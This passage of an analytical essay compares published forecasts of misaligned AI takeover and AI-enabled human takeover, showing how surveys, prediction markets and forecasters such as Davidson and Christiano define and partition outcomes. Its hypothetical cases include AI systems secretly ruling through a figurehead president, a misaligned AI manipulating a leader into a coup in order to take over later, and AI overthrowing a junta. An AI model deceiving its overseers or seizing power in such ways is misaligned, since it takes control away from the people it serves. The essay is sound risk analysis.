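| Median | 2% | 8% | 50% |

Dividing the medians in the bottom row would put AI's share at 25%, half the median share. The institute's method avoids this problem, but it cannot show what respondents meant by an AI catastrophe.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

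The institute's summary of Wave 9 describes the catastrophe in what seems to be the same question as both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related", which sounds much broader. The summary does not specify whether a massacre by people using obedient AI counts.

Other evidence is mixed. Wave 9 also covered smaller "AI-driven" disasters, which kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050. Some panelists named deliberate human weaponization of AI as a possible cause, though more expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Those who named weaponization evidently thought misuse could count in that question, and they may have assumed the same about the larger catastrophe.

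In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four AI models forecast similar risks. The institute said the models answered "a similar question" to the panel's, but the wording was narrower. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI was "the proximate cause", which usually means the immediate cause. If a general orders obedient drones to exterminate a population, a respondent could name either the drones or the general as the immediate cause. The models' median was 12.3% by 2100, against the experts' 5%, and differences in wording may explain part of that gap.

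AI's share can change a great deal depending on the reading. Suppose a respondent gives a 15% chance to a catastrophe from any cause, which matches the experts' median for rapid progress. An invented breakdown of that 15% follows.

| How the catastrophe happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems kill against the wishes of the people who deployed them | 6% |
| People deliberately use AI to kill | 4% |
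| A war or pandemic happens in which AI plays a smaller part | 3% |
| AI plays no part | 2% |

If only the first row counts, AI's share of the total is 40%. Including deliberate misuse raises it to 67%, and including every catastrophe in which AI plays any part raises it to 87%.

In their written explanations, panelists disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On this view, a nuclear war counts toward AI's share if, for example, an AI system gave the false warning that started it. Nearly all of the 15% can then be attributed to AI, even if AI doesn't raise the total. Those who gave AI a lower share rejected the premise and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own, which keeps AI's share down however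 dangerous AI is.

This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how often AI will start a war or help create a pathogen, and partly about when to attribute a catastrophe to AI. A follow-up question could separate the two by asking whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI. For example, if two armies use AI in a war they would have fought anyway, AI is involved in the war but did not cause it.

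The same disagreement affects how panelists classify mixed outcomes. A panelist who thinks everything is entangled with AI will count a massacre by the partnership's human faction as an AI catastrophe, while one who looks for a direct cause may blame the faction.

### Takeovers that kill fewer people

The death threshold excludes any takeover that leaves more than nine tenths of humanity alive, even a permanent one. Panelists disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach this threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some expected smaller, earlier disasters to trigger protective laws. That may be right for accidents, but a takeover could stay below the threshold because whoever takes control has no reason to kill so many people.

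The respondent from the earlier examples gives 12% to AI takeover alone, 6% to human takeover alone and 7% to mixed outcomes. This example assumes that half of the takeovers of each kind would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and it ignores all other catastrophes. If every such takeover counts as AI-related, the respondent will answer 12.5%. If human takeovers with obedient AI don't count, the answer is 9.5%, and if mixed outcomes don't count either, it is 6%. The choice of reading changes the answer by up to 6.5 points, while the death threshold removes 12.5 points from the respondent's 25% total for all takeovers.

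The new dashboard partly covers this gap, because the Forecasting Research Institute also has the AI models forecast "AI-enabled human disempowerment", which could include a bloodless takeover. A takeover that kills a tenth of humanity and subjugates the rest could count as both disempowerment and catastrophe, so those two figures cannot be added either. The phrase could also equally describe people disempowered by a dictator's obedient machines or by misaligned ones.

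### The forecast of authoritarian government

The panel's other question uses ratings published by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. Its Democracy Index uses 60 indicators in areas such as pluralism, civil liberties and political culture, according to Surf Wiki, an online reference site. The unit sorts countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. The latest edition, *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), reported that democracy had stabilised after eight years of decline.

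The unit currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no scenario assumed, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect that number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. The institute explains the 25% as the chance that two of the other eight countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) become authoritarian. Panelists who expected higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought rapid progress would widen the range of political outcomes, mostly by making undemocratic ones more likely.

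This 25% is a poor estimate of AI-enabled human takeover, and it could be too high or too low. It includes backsliding that a later election or revolution might reverse, and backsliding in which AI plays no part. But it leaves out a coup in the United States alone, which would bring the total to three, not four. If Forethought is right that a coup in the leading AI country could end in control of the world, the 25% might leave out the event that begins the most dangerous human takeover.

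A takeover in China or Russia would not change the total, because the index already puts both countries in its lowest class. If one government conquered the others, there might no longer be ten separate economies to rate, or anyone free to publish the ratings.

### The three test futures

Suppose the figurehead president rules Germany by 2040. His arrests and decrees would make the country authoritarian, raising the total by one, and its index rating would be the same whether or not the AI systems obeyed him. The raters look at how a country is governed, and they could lower its rating if they discovered that no human made its policies. But AI systems hiding their control could keep a parliament sitting and hold elections. If few people died, this version of the case might appear in neither forecast.

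If the president's systems killed a billion people instead, the same future would both count as a catastrophe and add to the number of authoritarian countries. The president's coup and the systems' later independence might each have contributed to the deaths, so even a panelist with a clear rule about misuse might struggle to decide whether AI directly caused them.

The succession can affect the two forecasts at different times. A junta that takes power in 2038 adds to the authoritarian total for 2040. If newer systems overthrow it in 2060 and kill most of humanity, the same scenario also adds to the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. If they spare people, the authoritarian total still includes the junta's rule, but neither forecast includes the permanent loss of control to AI. Deaths spread over time can also go uncounted. The junta's wars might kill 6% of humanity, and its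 successors another 6% twenty years later, without either episode reaching the threshold.

Under the partnership, the country would probably be rated authoritarian because of the human faction's rule, but the rating would not show that an AI system shared power. Without mass killing, the partnership would therefore look the same as an ordinary dictatorship in these forecasts.

### What an observable question gains and loses

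A better definition of takeover would cover more of these futures, but people would also have to be able to apply it. An observer in 2040 could count the dead or look up a country's rating, but might have no way to tell whether the figurehead president still controlled his AI systems or whether a junta's power would last. The institute chose outcomes that people can check, so it can score panelists' accuracy and compare their forecasts over time.

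The advantage is clearest for questions that resolve quickly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the previous wave, gives the experts' median forecast for the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours. While that survey was still open, the research group METR added to its results a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so panelists could soon learn how good their forecasts were.

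A precise rule can also exclude events that many people would expect it to cover. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The 10% threshold similarly excludes bloodless takeovers.

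The catastrophe forecasts will also be hard to check against events for a long time. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, that will be about as consistent with a forecast of 3% as with the experts' 0.3%. A clear test for whether an event has happened does not make its probability easier to judge in advance. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that probabilities of existential risk from AI are not based on any validated method. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, so he does not object to forecasting in general.

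The institute did not design Wave 9's two questions to be added and published no combined total. Adding the 10% and the 25% would combine the risk of mass death by 2100 with the risk of a certain number of authoritarian governments in 2040, and would count any future that produced both twice. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced the results of another survey from June 2026, in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of risk. They thought that, without further safeguards, 18 of the categories were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, which in that survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those 18 figures add up to more than 180%, which is too high to be a probability. The researchers warned readers not to combine them, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The categories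 included AI with dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, and all three test futures could fit both.

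## Forecasts that set AI takeover beside human takeover

If a survey asks for only one probability, readers can't add overlapping estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead or influence work on existential risk, asked attendees for a single probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They distinguished misaligned AI takeover from AI-enabled human takeover only when they asked where resources should go. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published.

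The median probability was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question does not mention AI, so a plague or a nuclear war could count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from such dangers, including nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so much of their answer depends on what "disempowerment" means.

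### Three readings of "disempowerment"

The AI Impacts surveys also did not define the word, so readers can only guess how respondents understood it. At the summit, a few people wrote down how they had interpreted it.

One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence" on it, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Reflected preferences are, roughly, what people would want after thinking carefully. By this standard, the figurehead and the succession normally count as disempowerment, because the systems in charge do not share the aims of the president or the junta and have no obvious reason to follow anyone else's. The partnership is harder to classify because, although the faction certainly influences the future, its members may never have reflected on what they want, and the respondent may have meant the preferences of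 humanity as a whole.

A second respondent set two conditions: humanity has lost control, and few or none of its values survive. Even the succession might fail the second condition, because the systems that overthrow the junta could ignore its wishes and still preserve much of what most people care about. The respondent's example of a future that should not count was one in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many human values. Nobody hands over deliberately in the succession, so the example doesn't establish whether the succession counts. The partnership fails the first condition if one faction's share of power means that humanity still has some control.

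The third comment was a question about how much control most of us have over how we spend our time even today. If the test is ordinary people's control rather than the species', all three test futures disempower nearly everyone, and so does a dictator whose machines obey him. But someone who thinks most people already have little control might decide that a dictatorship changes less than it seems to, and count none of these futures.

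The few comments don't show how many of the 59 held each view, so a reader can't tell how much of the 25% is human takeover.

### Votes on resources

The survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into addressing various dangers than they do now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover had a mean score of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover had a mean score of −0.14. This slight preference for less work came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

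One respondent answered mainly according to which dangers were most neglected. Another wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. The gap of almost a full point therefore does not mean that attendees thought human takeover was more likely.

As with the AI Impacts ratings of concern, a respondent who fears the figurehead case could ask for more work under either heading. Some work also serves both. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, cites alignment audits, which make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with another system's goals.

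One reader of the results thought the organisers had created an echo chamber by inviting people partly for their shared outlook, recommending memos in which prominent members of the same group promoted work on human takeover, and then polling everyone. The reader guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

The organiser who replied agreed that the group was selected, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk, and that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover. But the organiser said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser lacked full data on the timing. Another reader objected that campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers also worry about existential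 risk and often think about it differently. An attendee thought that about half of the five groups this reader listed were decently represented.

The first critic also found the resource question confusing. People who imagine a growing budget can vote for more of everything, while people who imagine a fixed one have to vote for less of something. The −0.14 may partly reflect how many attendees imagined a fixed budget and took from the better-known danger to pay for the others. The organiser's reply did not address this objection. It seems to deserve more weight than the complaint about memos because it would apply to any group of respondents.

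### One published pair and several halves

Few people have published probabilities for both AI takeover and human takeover. Paul Christiano has given figures for a longer list of outcomes, and Samotsvety's forecasters gave a probability for misaligned AI takeover but none for human takeover. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, came closest to giving both. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025), he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%. He called the number "very made up" and said that his probability for AI takeover was about the same.

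Davidson reached the 10% by multiplying rough guesses. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that anyone would do something egregious, such as secretly making the systems loyal to himself, or that the plan would work. Two such steps at 40% each give 16%, and the remaining uncertainty lowers that to around 10%. He wondered whether the figure should be higher, because company leaders and heads of state each have a route to power and perhaps he should add the two probabilities. Adding them would count a plot between a president and a chief executive twice, the same problem that arises when adding the probabilities of AI takeover and human takeover.

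The two forecasts also differ in scope, since the coup happens in one country, whereas "AI takeover" normally means a takeover of the world. Neither forecast has a deadline. Three weeks earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), Davidson had also put the chance of an American coup at about 10%, but within 30 years. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he put the risk at around 2% based only on existing political trends, ignoring AI.

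A coup in the United States would not by itself be a human takeover in the sense of lasting power over everyone else. Davidson told AXRP that an American dictator might try to dominate other countries, which a democratic government, with its many competing interests, probably would not do. If half of such coups led to lasting world power (an invented share), his 10% would imply a 5% chance of a human takeover starting in the United States. Coups elsewhere would add to that.

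Other sources give at most one of the two forecasts. In a comment on the summit results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, but he gave no figure for human takeover. He cited Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* for what would follow a takeover. Its definition requires that the AIs seriously violate their developer's intentions, are not under the control of some other human group, and seize effectively all power. It excludes power that AIs acquire by trading with humans, if they largely keep their side of the deal.

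By that definition, the succession is an AI takeover, and so is the figurehead case, provided the president has no power left. The partnership is not, because the faction still holds some power and the AI keeps its bargain. Forecasters who used this definition would have to count the partnership as a human takeover or put it in its own category.

In an 80,000 Hours article updated in December 2025, Rose Hadshar (2025) gives no probability for extreme power concentration, saying only that it is "high enough to be very concerning". She acknowledges in a note that there is no clean boundary between human and AI power concentration and that many scenarios will involve some of both. The article covers cases in which some humans still hold power, which probably includes the partnership scenario and excludes the figurehead scenario. The succession scenario fits only until the junta falls.

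The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a newer plan for slowing AI development. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo discusses how the plan would deal with loss of control and, separately, with concentration of power. This separates two policy problems but does not assign a probability to either.

| Source and date | AI takeover | Human takeover | Where mixed outcomes go |
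|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in AXRP, August 2025 | About 10%, no deadline | About 10% for a coup in the United States, no deadline | Not stated |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2025 | No figure | No figure | Acknowledges that many scenarios involve both |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | About 35% within ten years | No figure | Not stated; the definition he cited excludes the partnership |

Davidson did not say whether his two figures could be added. The other two rows have nothing to add.

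### What Davidson's two figures could mean

In the AXRP interview, Davidson described a president who thinks he has made the army's AI loyal to him, stages a coup with it, and is later replaced by the AI, which was misaligned all along. Forethought's report describes the same scenario. Davidson said that the danger of a coup is still real in this case, which suggests that it belongs in his coup figure. But it ends in an AI takeover, so it seems to belong in the figure for AI takeover too. When he explained why the coup figure was as low as 10%, one obstacle he mentioned was being confident that the AI isn't secretly misaligned, so he may have been thinking mainly of coups whose leaders stay in charge.

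In Davidson's view, the overlap between AI takeover and human takeover is probably not negligible. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked about a leader whom a misaligned AI tricks into staging a coup, he replied that "we're completely mixing these two threat models together". He expected most leaders who seize power to do it for ordinary human reasons. But he found it very plausible that a misaligned AI would encourage someone already tempted and arrange the coup so that the AI could take over later.

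For illustration, the table below gives mixed outcomes a 4% probability and treats every coup as a human takeover. Both published figures stay at 10% in every row.

| Which published figure includes mixed outcomes | AI takeover alone | Human takeover alone | Total, with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6% | 6% | 16% |
| AI takeover only | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| Human takeover only | 10% | 6% | 20% |
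| Neither | 10% | 10% | 24% |

A forecaster who publishes two equal figures can thus consider the unmixed dangers equally likely or consider one much more likely than the other. A second published pair would not help without the definitions, because a forecaster who held the beliefs in the first row but counted mixed outcomes only as AI takeovers would publish 10% and 6%.

The placement can also change what people decide to do. Forethought argued in a post about its coup report that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on coup prevention. A reader objected that, on those numbers, a human takeover might be good. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value but prevent an AI takeover that would destroy all of it, then it is an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover is above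 10%. Davidson's estimate of that chance is almost exactly 10%.

But the reader's calculation leaves out mixed outcomes. If one in five human takeovers eventually led to an AI takeover, the average loss after a human takeover would be 28% of the future's value, with 20% coming from those cases and 8% from the rest. The chance of AI takeover would then have to exceed 28% for a human takeover to look like an improvement.

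Finnveden raised a different problem with the objection. He argued that a successful coup is evidence that the AI was well aligned. If so, an AI takeover was probably unlikely in those futures anyway, and in most of them nobody would have taken over without the coup.

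## Three published ways of dividing the possible outcomes

Davidson's two figures are ambiguous because he did not say where mixed outcomes go. A forecaster can avoid that problem by first listing categories so that every possible future fits exactly one. The AI Impacts question that grades outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad does this, but its categories don't distinguish outcomes by who is in charge. Other writers have divided possible futures in ways that do relate to control.

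### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI*, published in April 2023 by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts the possible effects of AI into five scenarios. It borrows its format from a 1995 paper on computational complexity, whose five worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that cannot all be true together. Aaronson and Barak warned that their own division was looser, because they had picked extreme cases without trying to cover every possibility, the future might be a mixture, and humanity could move from one world to another.

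Three questions separate the worlds.

| World | Does AI run out of steam? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Is the result good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Not asked | Not asked |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Good |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Bad |
| Singularia | No | No | Good |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Bad |

In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In Futurama, people still use AI systems as tools, and most people benefit. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology enriches a tiny elite, spreads surveillance and destroys jobs. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI systems improve themselves until they are like an alien civilisation. They act as benevolent gods in Singularia, but in Paperclipalypse they are hostile or indifferent to people, who go extinct.

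The questions cover nearly every outcome, but the descriptions leave some out. If misaligned systems took permanent control and left almost everyone alive, a forecaster who followed the questions might choose Paperclipalypse, since civilisation would have changed beyond recognition for the worse. A forecaster who went by the descriptions would find that none fits, because humanity has survived and the machines are neither benevolent nor tools. A world ruled by a dictator whose superintelligent AI obeys him perfectly is also hard to place, because AI-Dystopia assumes much weaker technology.

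### Where a dystopia stops being run by people

In AI-Dystopia, AI removes "a central tool against oppression", people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. Forethought's report on coups describes the same danger. The essay's readers soon asked what happens when there is no longer a ruler giving the orders.

One reader imagined a dictator who builds a fully automatic police state and dies without an eligible successor. The police state carries on with no human in charge, though no machine has rebelled. The reader thought this was technically a separate outcome but easiest to group with AI-Dystopia. Aaronson went further in a reply to a second reader, suggesting that the worlds are points on a continuum and that a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively the Paperclipalypse. The second reader agreed only from the point of view of people without power, and added that preventing the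 two would take completely different actions.

Aaronson and Barak recommend antitrust and open-science rules to stop Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, because these rules keep power from concentrating in a few companies or governments. They think anything short of draconian regulation might be futile against Paperclipalypse. Counting AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse as one outcome hides this difference in policy.

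The figurehead case falls between these worlds. It resembles AI-Dystopia because daily life goes on and a president signs decrees, but the systems are no longer tools. If they eventually kill everyone, the outcome becomes Paperclipalypse. In the succession case, if the newer systems cause extinction, the outcome moves from one world to the other, which the essay allows. If they do not, the final stage does not clearly fit any of the worlds. The partnership case is closest to AI-Dystopia because a small human group still benefits, although its partner is an independent agent.

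### Forecasts of the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities, but forecasters have. The Metaculus question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks them to divide 100% among the worlds. It closes on 30 December 2049 and resolves two days later. In early November 2025, with 245 forecasters, the forecast was 30.6% for Futurama, 24.4% for AI-Dystopia and 19% for Singularia, leaving 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined.

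People have traded on the same five worlds on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Under the rules of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, the site's moderators will decide the outcome in 2150. The table compares the market's prices with an earlier Metaculus forecast.

| World | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% |
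| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% |

The sites disagree most about Singularia, followed by AI-Dystopia. Some of the disagreement might come from their deadlines, which are a century apart. If a junta takes power in 2045 and its machines exterminate humanity in 2060, the right answer is AI-Dystopia at the 2050 deadline and Paperclipalypse at the 2150 deadline. The sites also have different forecasters, and nobody can expect to profit from a bet that pays out in 2150. Paperclipalypse has traded at 30% in an older Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*, which its creator calls as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

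The number of worlds may also have influenced the answers. One reader of the original essay worried that people who knew little about the subject would see five possibilities and give each 20%. All the Metaculus figures in the table are within about 8 points of 20%. The Manifold prices are more spread out, so this tendency is at most a partial explanation.

Under the older Manifold market's rules, its creator will choose the closest world if none fits, and may split the payout proportionally among several worlds in an edge case. Suppose the creator splits every mixed outcome equally between AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse. A trader who gives mixed outcomes a 7% probability should then add 3.5 percentage points to each world, which keeps the total correct. The price of AI-Dystopia would then be the average share of the payout that the trader expects it to receive, rather than the probability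 of any particular event.

A participant asked whether power concentrated among the wealthy would count as AI-Dystopia. If it does, the category covers everything from sharp inequality to permanent tyranny, so Metaculus' 24.4% is a poor estimate of the chance of a human takeover.

### Christiano's three headline numbers

Paul Christiano quoted some probabilities on a podcast in 2023 and people misunderstood him, so he published a fuller set of personal guesses with three main figures. He gave 22% to AI takeover, 20% to most people dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity irreversibly damaging its future within the same ten years.

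These figures add up to 88%, but they overlap heavily. Christiano also published the parts of each figure, which a reader can use to work out a partition.

| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22%? | Part of the 20%? | Part of the 46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover in which most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takeover that most people survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
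| The future is ruined in some other way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The 46% includes the entire 22% chance of a takeover. The 20% chance of mass death only partly overlaps with the 22%, because half of the takeovers leave most people alive and some mass deaths happen without a takeover. Subtracting the 11% overlap, the chance of a takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 20 − 11, or 31%.

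Christiano avoids double counting by wording each outcome to exclude the ones before it. His 46% consists of takeover, "additional" extinction, and messing up the future "in some other way". He splits takeover similarly, with humans building the AI that takes over in 15% of futures. In another 7%, the AI that humans build does not take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows later.

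The figures in the list don't fit together exactly in two places. The 22% includes later takeovers, while the 46% has a ten-year limit, but Christiano told a reader that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years. He also treated most people dying as nearly the same as extinction, and admitted that this was imprecise. A war that killed 60% of humanity and left survivors who rebuilt would count toward the 20%, but arguably not toward the 46%.

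### Mixed outcomes in Christiano's list

Christiano defines an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and humanity has failed to build systems that share its values or care a lot about helping it. The definition doesn't require that people die or that the future be terrible. The figurehead case fits it well because the systems govern in practice. The succession also fits well, and it belongs to the 15% part of the 22% if people built the newer systems, or to the 7% part if the junta's obedient AI did.

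It is less clear whether the partnership counts as a takeover, because the AI systems share control with humans. If it doesn't, it can go under the last heading, where Christiano's examples include "creating a permanent dystopia". Either way, it is counted only once. Suppose he gives such partnerships a 3% probability and has included them in takeover. Moving them to the last heading would lower takeover from 22% to 19% and raise the last heading from 15% to 18%, leaving the total at 46%.

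Christiano's list has no separate probability for human takeover. If a dictator with obedient AI ruins the future, that outcome belongs in the 15%, or in the 9% if he kills most people. Christiano could therefore give at most 24%, the sum of the two, to ruinous human takeovers without an AI takeover. His actual figure must be lower, because the 24% also covers wars, terrorism, unwise commitments and humanity driving itself crazy.

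One reader had thought Christiano's probability of doom was closer to 20% than to 50%, but learned from the list that the comparable figure was 46%. Christiano would not describe all of that as risk "from AI", because some of it comes from other dangers that arrive sooner as AI speeds up change. He also warned people not to read much into the numbers. He might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, so moving a few points of mixed outcomes between headings would change his figures by less than they could vary from day to day.

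### Whether the 22% still stands

No revised version of the whole list seems to have appeared. The closest thing to an update is in Christiano's Hinton Lectures of November 2026, where he put the chance of AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) includes the lectures and an introduction.

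The difference between 22% and 50% does not show that his estimate has risen, because the 22% took into account the efforts people will make to prevent a takeover. In 2023 he also guessed the chance of a takeover without any such effort. He put it at 50%, first for takeover in general and then, on reflection, for takeover by systems that humans build. The conditions are not quite the same, but on the closest comparison his view has hardly changed.

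He sounds more alarmed in other remarks. He thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, though he gave no number. A Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, quotes him as telling his audience that the most likely scenario for most of them was death in an accident caused by AI. This may be consistent with his earlier 20% for most people dying, though it sounds far worse, because it has no deadline and the most likely cause of death can have a probability well below half.

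The outcome described can change when others report an estimate. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) gives a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if development continues at full speed. Christiano's 2023 list allows for takeovers that are not disasters and many disasters that are not takeovers. The 50% and the earlier 22% therefore apply under different conditions and possibly to different events.

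### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead describes four main ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years.

In a *technical plateau*, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research needed to build such AI. Under *alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity, even if they aren't kind. Under *oversight*, some systems do aim to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

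The stories can overlap. Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway, in which case either plateau could explain its survival. The philosophers compare this to a castaway whom two companies might rescue. If both send a boat, it does not matter which one saved him. To calculate his chances, we need the probability that the first company sends a boat and the probability that the second does if the first does not.

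Humanity similarly has four layers of protection, and each one matters only if those before it fail. The probability of destruction is

P(destruction) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given that 1, 2 and 3 failed)

If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the futures divide like this.

| What happens | Calculation | Share of all futures |
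|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% |
| Cultural plateau | 50% of the remaining 50% | 25% |
| Alignment | 50% of the remaining 25% | 12.5% |
| Oversight | 50% of the remaining 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Destruction | What is left | 6.25% |

Adding four separate answers of 50% would have given a 200% chance of survival.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance gets a 66% probability of destruction, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%, a difference of a factor of 6,561. The philosophers mistakenly apply that factor to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three (34% against 99.99%). They consider the optimist's numbers unreasonable given the difficulties each story faces, and conclude that the risk is significant, for example "at least 5%".

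### Surviving under a dictator

Cappelen and colleagues use "destruction" for extinction, for a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and for a loss of autonomy in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

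This test depends much more on how much freedom people have left than on who governs them. A gentle AI takeover therefore counts as survival. On a strict reading, a human dictatorship that leaves most people alive does too, because the definition covers only domination by AI systems. If the dictator's machines control every detail of daily life, a reader could argue that people have lost their autonomy to AI, even though the machines follow the dictator's orders.

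Each of the three test futures could count as survival or destruction. People under the figurehead or the partnership survive if the systems leave them alone at home. After the succession, survival depends on how the last set of rulers behaves. The 93.75% chance of survival in the example above may therefore include many takeovers of every kind, so it does not measure the chance that humanity stays in charge.

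Counting human takeover as doom would substantively affect the arguments, although the philosophers invite readers to substitute their own definition and say that doing so will not. If a reader decides that life under a permanent dictator is not survival, the alignment layer can work and the outcome can still be doom, because AI that obeys the dictator may have no goal of destroying humanity. Even a technical plateau might not help if weaker AI is enough to keep a tyrant in power. The reader would have to estimate how often each kind of success still ends in dictatorship, and the formula does not include those estimates.

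### Stories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Leonard Dung praised the method in a published reply but doubted that four stories were enough. He imagined many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and completely beyond human control. Humanity survives because the other systems would stop any one of them from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had classed such a standoff as a limit case of oversight, but people don't detect or disable anything in it.

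Cappelen and colleagues had suggested adding a fifth option for all other survival stories. Dung grants that this would make the list logically complete, but he denies that it would fix the estimate, because nobody can judge the probability of a collection of scenarios without some concrete idea of what is in it. Broadening an existing category doesn't help either. If oversight officially includes the standoff but the forecaster never thinks of it, the forecast leaves out its probability, making the estimated chance of survival too low and the estimated risk too high.

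The size of the error depends on what is missing. If unlisted stories have a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four layers fail, the risk in the example falls from 6.25% to 5%. If they have a 50% chance, it falls to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues saw no obvious reason why extra options would prove the strong optimist right. Even 3.1% is far above 0.01%, though it is below their own example of a significant risk.

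Dung may be too strict about what people can estimate. A mechanic could use repair records to estimate how often cars fail for unlisted reasons. No such records exist for advanced AI, so his point is stronger here than in general. Some people have made estimates anyway. One reader, responding to Christiano's list, put 31% on doom, 36% on things going fine and 33% on a future that fitted none of the reader's categories very well. The reader was candid in leaving so much unclassified, but this means the chance of doom could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

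Prediction markets have the same difficulty. Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* includes an "Other" option, with examples such as a war that halts AI progress. For mixed cases, the judge will pick the most salient immediate cause. This rule gives every future one answer, but it does not help traders think of the futures that belong under "Other".

### The same gap in a list of catastrophes

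The older method of estimating AI risk starts with stories of destruction, such as misaligned AI or deliberate misuse, and adds up their risks. Dung pointed out that this total is a lower bound, because each story covers only part of the danger and any forgotten catastrophe is left out. Starting with stories of survival gives an upper bound, since forgetting a way to survive makes the risk look too high. He recommended using both methods.

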